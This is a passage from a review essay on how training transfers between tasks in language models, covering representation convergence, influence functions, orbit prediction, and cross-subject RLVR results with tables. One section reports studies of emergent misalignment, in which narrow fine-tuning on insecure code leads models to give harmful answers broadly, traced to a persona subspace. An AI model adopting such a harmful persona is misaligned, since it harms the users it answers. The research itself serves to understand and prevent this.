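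When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew. The two kinds of model seem to form similar broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

Evidence on recent models is mixed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the captions make a large difference. With the Wikipedia captions, the correlation between similarity to a vision model and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46. With careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, and cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length only lowered it to 0.59. But similarity had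 no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems.

A further difficulty, described in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), is that some language models represent different captions of the same scene much alike, while others are more sensitive to each caption's details. This sensitivity also varies with size within a model family. Correcting for it changes the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with scale.

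Overall, the evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that better models increasingly agree on broad categories and on which things are alike. This agreement should help with tasks that depend on those categories, but the GSM8K result suggests that it is less closely related to mathematical reasoning. Koepke and colleagues note that some of the agreement may also come from overlapping internet data.

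Models of the same kind have more similar representations than models of different kinds. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) uses this similarity to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples.

Similar representations don't guarantee transfer. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that they represented small molecules in substantially similar ways. On inputs unlike their training data, the representations depended mainly on each model's design, which the researchers took as a sign that the models transfer poorly between kinds of matter.

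### Procedures learned from text

Researchers can also find out what tasks share by tracing a model's answers back to its training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a training document had been given more or less weight. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions.

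Answers to factual and maths questions depended on different kinds of document. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions, but only 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced the maths answers often showed a method, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others.

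The models applied a method to numbers that did not appear in the influential documents, which is evidence of transfer, but only of near transfer. A document's influence on one type of maths question generally did not predict its influence on another, so the study found little sign of a single reasoning skill. Computer code may be an exception, since it was unusually influential for all the maths tasks.

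There is some evidence that this changes with model size. The larger model depended less on any individual document when reasoning. Grosse and colleagues (2023), whose method Ruis and colleagues adapted, had also found that larger models rely on training documents that are more abstractly related to their answers.

The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so Ruis and colleagues may have missed some of the most influential ones. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises studies of this kind for not explicitly checking that influential documents have the properties relevant to the model's behaviour. Ruis and colleagues did read many of the documents, and in a smaller fine-tuning experiment they showed that removing influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But they could not pretrain the two models again to check their estimates.

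More recent experiments avoid this problem by changing the training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training language models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before training them on ordinary language, code or maths. Models of several sizes then learned more from the ordinary data. Since the abstract data contained no facts about the world, the models must have gained something more like a way of handling information. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different types of procedural data improve different skills. This fits the idea of a collection of reusable procedures better than the idea of one general ability.

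### Predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity

A network can also do very well on its source task without learning the features that a closely related task needs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions of the planets' next positions in new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

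The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, using geometric patterns. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law is much more useful for transfer, because it applies to many problems besides orbits.

To see whether the network had learned something like Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, they then used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. It found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

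A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network may have had no way to infer the mass from positions. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula they recovered was still wrong.

They found the same kind of problem in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when fine-tuned on new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This doesn't hurt their predictions of legal moves, but it does hurt when the task is to say which player has more pieces. Networks that kept track of the board better also transferred better to such tasks.

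In the toy model, the pretraining task did not require the eleventh feature. A network learns whatever lowers its loss on the source task, which may not include what the next task requires.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to its design rather than to prediction itself. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and a transformer initially treats neighbouring bins as unrelated. The 2026 team added simple assumptions, such as that nearby positions are similar, and limited how much of the past the network could use. The network learned a Newtonian model, based on forces, when it could use only the recent past, and a Keplerian model, based on the shape of the whole orbit, when it could use a longer stretch.

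This suggests that the failure is avoidable, but it also shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the more transferable solution. Vafa and colleagues' network was tiny by current standards and was trained only on orbits, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often large language models have the same problem.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning sometimes transfers much further than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how it largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. The models must therefore have picked up something about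 the intent behind the code.

That 2026 study traces the effect to a structure that exists before fine-tuning. The researchers looked at a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. They found a small set of directions in the activations shared by harmful training data from four unrelated subjects. They interpreted this set as a persona, roughly the kind of character the model is playing. When they removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

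In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found signs that the structure exists before the narrow fine-tuning. They could use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar ways. But it affected the alignment of answers to some questions much more than others.

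The cause is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment occurs across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning trains only one adapter of the simplest kind. It also cites evidence that different fine-tuning datasets can produce different kinds of misalignment, which would be hard to explain with a single persona.

Still, the experiments with activations are good evidence that apparently unrelated tasks share internal structure. In the toy model, learning a new task changes only how the network combines its features. If fine-tuning instead changes a feature that many tasks use, or how strongly that feature is active, it can change the network's behavior on all of those tasks at once. This would explain how a narrow dataset can have such broad effects.

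It also means that broad transfer isn't always useful. Training a model on insecure code changes its answers to unrelated questions, which is far transfer, but the change makes the model worse. In the persona study, spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, much as more varied source tasks help a network learn shared features in Du and colleagues' model.

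## Whether reinforcement learning in one subject improves others

Most open research on RLVR trains models only on maths and code, because a program can easily check those answers. If this training also makes a model better at medicine or planning, developers could get general ability from an almost unlimited supply of maths problems. Otherwise, they have to write checkable problems for every subject, which is hardest for tasks without clear right answers.

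### One step of training

Nearly all the experiments in this section use the same form of RLVR, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program works out how far each reward is above or below the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This number is the answer's advantage.
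4. An update to the network's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of the change keeps any one step from altering the model too much.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 2.6, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

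The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces everything the model wrote to reach a correct answer. This may include habits that are useful in other subjects, such as checking intermediate results. But the grading program also has to find the answer, usually in a box or between two tags. A model that solves the problem but writes the answer in the wrong place gets no reward. Learning where to put the answer can raise scores in every subject that uses the same format, without improving reasoning.

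### Training on one subject and testing on all of them

In the standard experiment, researchers take several copies of one model, train each on a different subject, and test every copy on all the subjects. The results form a table with a row for each subject trained on and a column for each subject tested.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base, using 5,000 problems in each of four subjects. The logic problems are all knights-and-knaves problems, in which the solver has to work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. The puzzles are of 36 other types. Each cell below gives the gain in percentage points, with the transfer ratio in brackets. A ratio of 1 means the gain equals the gain from direct training.

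| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | +25.7 (1) | +9.0 (0.33) | +9.0 (0.12) | +3.8 (0.14) |
| Science | +20.8 (0.81) | +27.3 (1) | +3.6 (0.05) | +2.3 (0.09) |
| Logic | +24.2 (0.94) | +13.4 (0.49) | +76.6 (1) | +3.4 (0.13) |
| Puzzles | +18.2 (0.71) | +18.5 (0.68) | +12.8 (0.17) | +26.7 (1) |

Training on any of the four subjects improved maths. Training on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles improved it 94% as much as maths training did, but maths training improved logic only 12% as much as logic training did. Differences of a few points mean little, because the four copies of the model scored from 36.4% to 41.8% on the maths test at the first training step, when they were still almost identical.

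The gain in science is poor evidence of better scientific reasoning. Maths training raised the model's score on GPQA, a science test, from about 10% to 19.6%, but each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The model presumably started so low because it often failed to give an answer in the required form.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar asymmetry with Guru, their collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each subject. The models improved at maths, code and science when trained on other subjects, but barely improved at logic, simulation (predicting a piece of code's output) or questions about tables unless trained on the subject itself.

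They also tested models that other groups had trained mainly on maths. Two of these, each with 7 billion parameters, scored 1% or less on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues. A model of the same size trained on all of Guru, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4%.

Some results look more like general transfer. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) describe a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on games, its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. They suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carried over from games to algebra. But in a separate experiment, training on games raised the score on an unseen game only from zero to 3.3%, or about five right answers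 in 150. The model must have gained something other than skill at games that helped with algebra.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan et al., 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on maths raised its average score on logic puzzles by 13.35 points but lowered its average score on coding by 3.23 points.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 existing models trained by RLVR with the versions they started from. On average, models trained on code gained 9.49 points on code tests and 15.44 on maths tests. Models trained on maths, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points on knowledge-heavy tests, such as those on law, finance and medicine.

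The averages for code depend mostly on two of the five code-trained models, both from the Absolute Zero project. Those two gained 30.1 and 25.0 points on code, while the other three changed by +4.6, −1.9 and −6.3 points. The 18 models also differed in their data, training methods and starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training subject.

Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment, training three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. The copy trained on maths gained 3.13 points in maths and lost 1.81 points on everything else. None of the three copies significantly improved its combined score on tests outside its own area.

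The table below lists changes in percentage points and changes relative to the starting score separately. It gives no relative change for the figures from Hu and colleagues because they are averages over many tests.

| Study | Starting model | Trained on → tested on | Change in points | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues, existing models | Various | Code → code | +9.49 | – |
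| Hu and colleagues, existing models | Various | Code → maths | +15.44 | – |
| Hu and colleagues, existing models | Various | Maths, code or both → knowledge-heavy tests | −0.27 | – |
| Hu and colleagues, controlled | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Maths → everything else | −1.81 | – |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Games → algebra | +21.8 | +91% |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Maths → puzzles | +13.35 | +147% |
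| Li, Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Maths → code | −3.23 | −5% |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Logic → maths | +24.2 | +66% |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Science → puzzles | +2.3 | +150% |

The 150% in the last row is a rise from only 1.5% to 3.9%.

Researchers also disagree about whether maths is a good source. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models, each on 1,000 problems from one of six subjects. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, while training on maths raised it by only 5.0, and maths was among the least transferable subjects overall. A month later, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reported that maths was the strongest of four sources and helped every other subject. That paper calculates a minimum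 accuracy that each model should reach on new questions, rather than comparing plain test scores. It also uses different subjects, including writing database queries, which matters because how well a source transfers depends partly on which targets the researchers chose.

### Why the results differ

The most popular explanation for the asymmetry is the pretraining data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen models were pretrained on a great deal of maths, code and science, so they already have abilities in these subjects that almost any RLVR can bring out. Their pretraining included far less about knights and knaves or Zebra puzzles, so they have to learn those skills directly. Yang, Wang and colleagues offer the same explanation for their results. Neither group varied the pretraining data to test it.

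There is good indirect evidence, though, that RLVR can bring out maths ability a model already has. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models got better at maths after RLVR with random rewards, with rewards for wrong answers, or with a single training problem. A model can't learn much maths from random rewards, so it must already have had the ability. These methods worked much less well on other model families. Similarly, when Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same kinds of generated maths problems, Qwen gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and Llama gained 1.1.

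This explanation also fits an odd result in the controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues. Training on knowledge-heavy questions made the model better at maths but worse at knowledge-heavy questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills that maths requires. A simpler explanation seems to be that a Qwen model's maths improves after almost any RLVR.

Transfer also depends on the difficulty of the training problems and the tests. In the Guru experiments, training on other subjects helped with easier maths and coding tests much more than with harder ones, such as the AIME maths competition. Cheng and colleagues also trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of maths problems and another mostly on hard ones. The second copy scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. A study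 that uses hard training problems and easy tests in other subjects could therefore find negative transfer where another study finds none.

The effects of prompts and formats can be even larger. Li, Pan and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on knights and knaves puzzles, with a prompt to reason first and then put the answer between tags. With the same prompt at test time, the model scored 73.2% on MATH500, a set of maths problems. With Qwen's usual prompt, it scored 1.8%. The model was the same in both tests, so a table of scores by training and test subject may partly reflect which prompts matched.

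Their finding that maths training helps with puzzles looks weaker when the base model is compared with the instruction-tuned version. Maths training with RLVR raised the base model's score on Zebra puzzles from 0.3% to 18.4%, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's score from 31.5% to 24.6%. Much of the base model's gain therefore probably came from getting better at following instructions. The results on knights and knaves puzzles are better evidence of transfer because both versions improved, the base model from 17.9% to 26.4% and the instruction-tuned one from 10.1% to 26.9%.

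The harm to coding is also hard to interpret. After training on one set of maths problems, the base model's score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, another test of short Python programs. A general loss of coding skill would have lowered both scores.

However, some negative transfer does seem to reflect what the model learned. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual puzzles and games, attributes its worst cases to default strategies that work in the source task but are wrong in the target. Tasks with a similar structure are more likely to share a good strategy. In the negotiation games from Hua and colleagues, the two largest gains came from transfer between two games about haggling over a price. Training on the first raised the score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502.

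The order of subjects matters too. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on maths and then science, it scored 83% on maths and 41% on science. Training on science first gave 77.8% and 25.4%. The later maths training had undone much of what the model learned about science, a kind of harm that a table of single-subject runs doesn't reveal. Logic suffered from science training in either order, but mixing the two subjects together improved both. (These experiments score maths-only training at 82.8%, compared with 66.3% at the end of the single-subject runs above, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

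### Whether larger models transfer more

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran the most direct test of whether this kind of transfer grows with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on maths alone, using about 50,000 problems. On unseen maths problems, their results fit the formula

log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N)

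where L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, X is the amount of training data or computation, N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level. The learning efficiency k(N) determines how quickly errors fall, and it follows

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

so it rises with size towards a ceiling, K_max, and reaches half of it when N equals N₀. Larger models learned maths more efficiently, but the advantage grew more slowly beyond about 32 billion parameters.

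Outside maths, the training improved scores on code and science only marginally, and larger models got worse at Zebra puzzles. The decline may look worse in larger models partly because small models can hardly solve any of these puzzles, so their scores have little room to fall. Even so, there was no sign that transfer grew with model size, unlike in the Python experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, where larger models benefited more from pretraining on English.

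Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues report that as model size grows, the average gain in the training subject increases by 16.5% more than the gain elsewhere. But their results within model families vary too much for a few models to establish a trend. The Absolute Zero model with 7 billion parameters lost 23.3 points outside its training subject, while the one with 14 billion gained 24.3.

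### New ability or greater reliability

If RLVR mainly brings out what a model can already do, then a gain in maths from logic training is not quite what people usually mean by transfer. The model would be using an old skill more reliably, not applying a new one elsewhere. Researchers have argued about this mostly in terms of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers sampled from a model is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

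pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RLVR, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 64 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98^64) of solving the second. Its pass@64 is therefore about 86%, while the trained model's is 50%. RLVR has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

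*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with their base models on maths, coding and visual problems. Across several model families and RLVR methods, the trained models did better when allowed few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up or overtook them as the number of attempts rose to 256 or more. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models find right answers in fewer attempts, without extending what they can solve.

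How GRPO works gives a reason to expect this. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model gets no signal from the problems it can't yet solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard RLVR but argues that it doesn't limit reinforcement learning in general. With some outside structure, such as a sequence that starts with problems the model can sometimes solve, the model can produce right answers and learn from them.

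Transfer could have a similar effect, since practice on easier problems in one subject might produce the first successes in another.

Cheng and colleagues replied with evidence that the pattern depends on the task and the model. On AIME problems, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter base model and its RLVR-trained version crossed at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead throughout the range they tested. On Zebra puzzles, the trained models were ahead at both sizes. The smaller one levelled off at about k = 32, but the larger one kept improving.

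The Zebra result is probably the best evidence in this exchange that RLVR can add an ability. However, the experiment with Li, Pan and colleagues' base model suggests that the early failure was partly a failure to follow instructions, and learning the answer format can also make a model appear to solve a wider range of problems. The AIME result at 32 billion parameters is less affected by this, but it covers only 30 problems.

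Cheng and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that much longer RLVR training produced solutions the base model missed even with extensive sampling, especially where the base model had been weak.

Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. RLVR tends to make a model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@k at large k. Cheng and colleagues recovered some of the loss by sampling more randomly, without further training. So a model with a low pass@256 may be able to use an approach but rarely try it. Large values of k can also overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

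The two views are closer than they first seem. In subjects that were common in pretraining, ordinary RLVR seems to mostly improve reliability. For rarer kinds of problem, and perhaps for larger models or longer training, some of the improvement seems to be new ability. Reliability is valuable because a user who asks once gets pass@1 performance, not pass@256. But it is weaker evidence than new ability that models are becoming more general, in the sense of being able to learn new kinds of thing.

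### Imitation and reinforcement

The main alternative to RLVR is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers that someone else wrote. RLVR instead reinforces answers that the model produced itself. Several studies have found that supervised fine-tuning transfers less well.

Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models that take both text and images on tasks including finding a route through city streets, then changed the rules or the images. Models trained by reinforcement learning handled the changes, while models trained by imitation tended to apply the rules they had memorised. The models still needed some imitation training first, so that their answers had a stable format and reinforcement learning could then improve them.

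*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking failure. The researchers made false statements by removing one condition from a theorem. Qwen3-4B had to give a counterexample, a case that meets the remaining conditions but not the conclusion, and a program checked it. They first trained the model to imitate correct counterexamples, then continued with RLVR.

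To see what else had changed, the researchers gave the model 347 true theorems and counted how many it recognised as true. The original model recognised 27%. After imitation, it recognised none in any of the four training runs. Every statement in the training data had been false, so the model had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample whatever the question. When they asked it directly whether each theorem was true or false, it called 70% false.

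RLVR repaired this, even though its training statements were all false too, but how well it worked depended on the reward. One version rewarded the model only for contradicting the conclusion, so a failed attempt earned no more than giving up. Models trained this way recognised 66% of the true theorems. The other version gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions and penalised giving up, so trying always earned more than giving up. Those models recognised only 33%, although they were just as good at finding counterexamples.

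The drop to zero is convincing, and it also occurred in Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family. The rise to 66% is harder to interpret. The original model's 27% was artificially low because the model often ran out of space before giving a verdict, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish its answers.

The training also improved the model's ordinary maths. On GSM8K, the score fell from 83% to 82% after imitation, then rose to 88% after RLVR. The original model already formatted its GSM8K answers correctly, so this gain probably reflects better reasoning. On MATH-500, the score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and 65% after RLVR, but Zouak and colleagues attribute part of that rise to formatting. Imitation and RLVR aren't evenly compared, since imitation took less than five minutes on their hardware and each RLVR run took about nine hours.

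The results also bear on the dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new ability. In the run reported in most detail, imitation raised pass@1 on counterexamples from 0.30 to 0.35, and RLVR then raised it to 0.50. Pass@8 rose from 0.49 to 0.64 after imitation, but only to about 0.68 after RLVR. Most of the increase in the range of problems the model could solve within a few attempts therefore came from imitation, while RLVR mainly made the model more reliable.

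This fits another finding from Yue and colleagues, that distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's detailed reasoning, stayed well ahead of the base model even at large k. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that distillation can also match or beat reinforcement learning at reasoning in fairly small models. It attributes the usual weakness of imitation partly to the training examples and proposes filtering them.

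So imitation doesn't always make a model memorise. It can teach a model methods it would rarely have found by itself, but if the examples are narrow, the model may apply those methods to problems they don't suit. RLVR also has narrow effects, such as the drop in Zebra scores after maths training.

### What small open models can show

Nearly all the controlled experiments in this section use open models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Researchers can run properly controlled comparisons on these models and can find problems, such as mismatched prompts, that would mislead someone comparing finished products. But the size of an effect in a small model is a poor guide to its size in a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

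One reason is that many of the experiments use Qwen, whose maths improves after almost any RLVR. The experiments also train on few problems, usually a few thousand to a few tens of thousands. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they trained only on maths and did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

A developer building a general assistant also wouldn't train it on a single subject, and mixtures usually do better. In experiments by Yang, Liu and colleagues, a random mixture of six subjects beat training on any one subject, on every target. They gained a further 1.6 to 2.8 points, averaged over all the tests, by choosing subjects during training, favouring those whose updates change the network in a similar direction to updates from the others. Li, Pan and colleagues got their best overall average, 56.57%,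 by combining maths, code and puzzles, although that model did worse on puzzles than one trained on puzzles alone.

These results are good evidence that RLVR can make a model broader. They are weaker evidence of transfer, because the training mixtures include the subjects in the tests. Cheng and colleagues also included two tests from outside their six subjects. The Guru model with 7 billion parameters did slightly worse on both than the best comparable model. The 32-billion-parameter version matched the best comparable model on a test of following instructions and beat it by 5.5 points on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks. This hints that broad training carries over better in larger models, but two tests are too few to establish that.

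Models at or near the frontier in early 2025 also provide some evidence. Stojanovski and colleagues tested several on their harder problems. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason by reinforcement learning, scored 63.5% and 59.5%. The best model without such training, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.5%. The researchers take the 22-point gap as a sign that RLVR develops broadly useful skills. They may be right, but the models came from different companies and differed in size, pretraining data and answer length, any of which could account for part of the gap.

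## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that need judgement

RLVR works only where a program can check the answer, and much human work can't be checked this way. A program can't check whether a lawyer was right to advise a client to settle, or whether a scientist chose the best experiment, and people may not know for years. If training on maths and code does not improve this kind of judgement, models could become far better than people at checkable work but remain mediocre at the rest.

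In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where besides maths and coding developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far improvement on automatically graded tasks will carry over to other tasks.

Automatic grading lets a model make more attempts at a task. If people have to grade every attempt, the developer's budget limits the number of attempts, and harder tasks need more specialised graders. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

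Toner distinguishes between whether a task is easy to check and whether it has a definite answer. Whether a reaction will produce a particular chemical has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. Writing a poem that fits a list of constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether the poem fits them.

Developers can extend automatic grading by having a language model judge the answers. This can work even if the model couldn't do the task itself, just as someone who can't design a logo may recognise a good one. But the model's grades may not reflect what the developers care about, and they can only find out by trying.

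Toner already saw some spillover from checkable tasks to others, since noticing a mistake or breaking a problem into parts is useful almost everywhere. She guessed that developers would find ways to automatically grade only a small proportion of the tasks people want done, but that models would then need only small, hand-made datasets to do well at many others. She did not know how much each dataset could cover. One might be enough for a whole personal assistant, or booking flights and scheduling meetings might each need their own.

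Finished products are poor evidence of whether gains on checkable tasks carry over. OpenAI's web-research tool Deep Research got strong reviews, but Toner couldn't tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade browsing tasks on a large scale or whether the tool's ability came mostly from earlier training on maths and code.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Reinforcement learning can work without checkable answers if something else supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's preferences between answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores whatever the main model writes.

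A model trained by RLVR usually differs from one trained by RLHF in two ways, because it practises on different prompts and gets its rewards from a different source. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts of one of three kinds or a mixture:

- competition maths problems
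- questions from the web, mostly in science and engineering
- chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, which was never given the known answers. Chat requests have no known answers, so only the reward model could score the responses to them.

The table shows some of the results as percentages. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation. A language model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly how often it picks the tested model's answer.

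| Prompts | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
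| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Gains from maths training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) carried over partly to chat. Maths RLVR raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, compared with 56.9 for chat training, so the transfer ratio (the first gain divided by the second) was 0.45. On Arena-Hard the ratio was 0.71. Transfer from chat to maths was stronger. Chat training raised the maths score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for maths RLVR, a ratio of 0.93, although only 4.4% of the chat requests were about maths.

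The gains in conversation from training with a verifier also levelled off. With maths RLVR, the AlpacaEval score was 27.2% a third of the way through training and 29.9% at the end. With chat training, it rose from 42.4% to 61.2% between the same two points. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3%.

Changing the reward alone did little on maths problems, where the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.7 on web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when good and bad answers can differ in ways other than the final result, which is seldom true of competition maths.

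The ratios of 0.45 and 0.71 probably overstate how much maths training helps with conversation. About a quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, compared with 3% after maths RLVR, so part of the gain came from learning to finish an answer. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained it to follow instructions. Maths RLVR raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%, giving a ratio of 0.17. On Arena-Hard the ratio was 0.06.

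The transfer from chat to maths also needs a caveat, because Qwen models tend to get better at maths after almost any reinforcement learning. An error analysis did find that Qwen's gains on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning mistakes, not tidier formatting. But the Llama model gained less than four points on MATH500 from either kind of training, so chat training matched maths RLVR partly because neither helped much.

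Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which is twice as large. The transfer ratio from maths RLVR to AlpacaEval was 0.43, almost the same as for the smaller model, and the ratio for Arena-Hard fell to 0.59. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these results that larger models transfer more of their gains from checkable tasks to open-ended ones.

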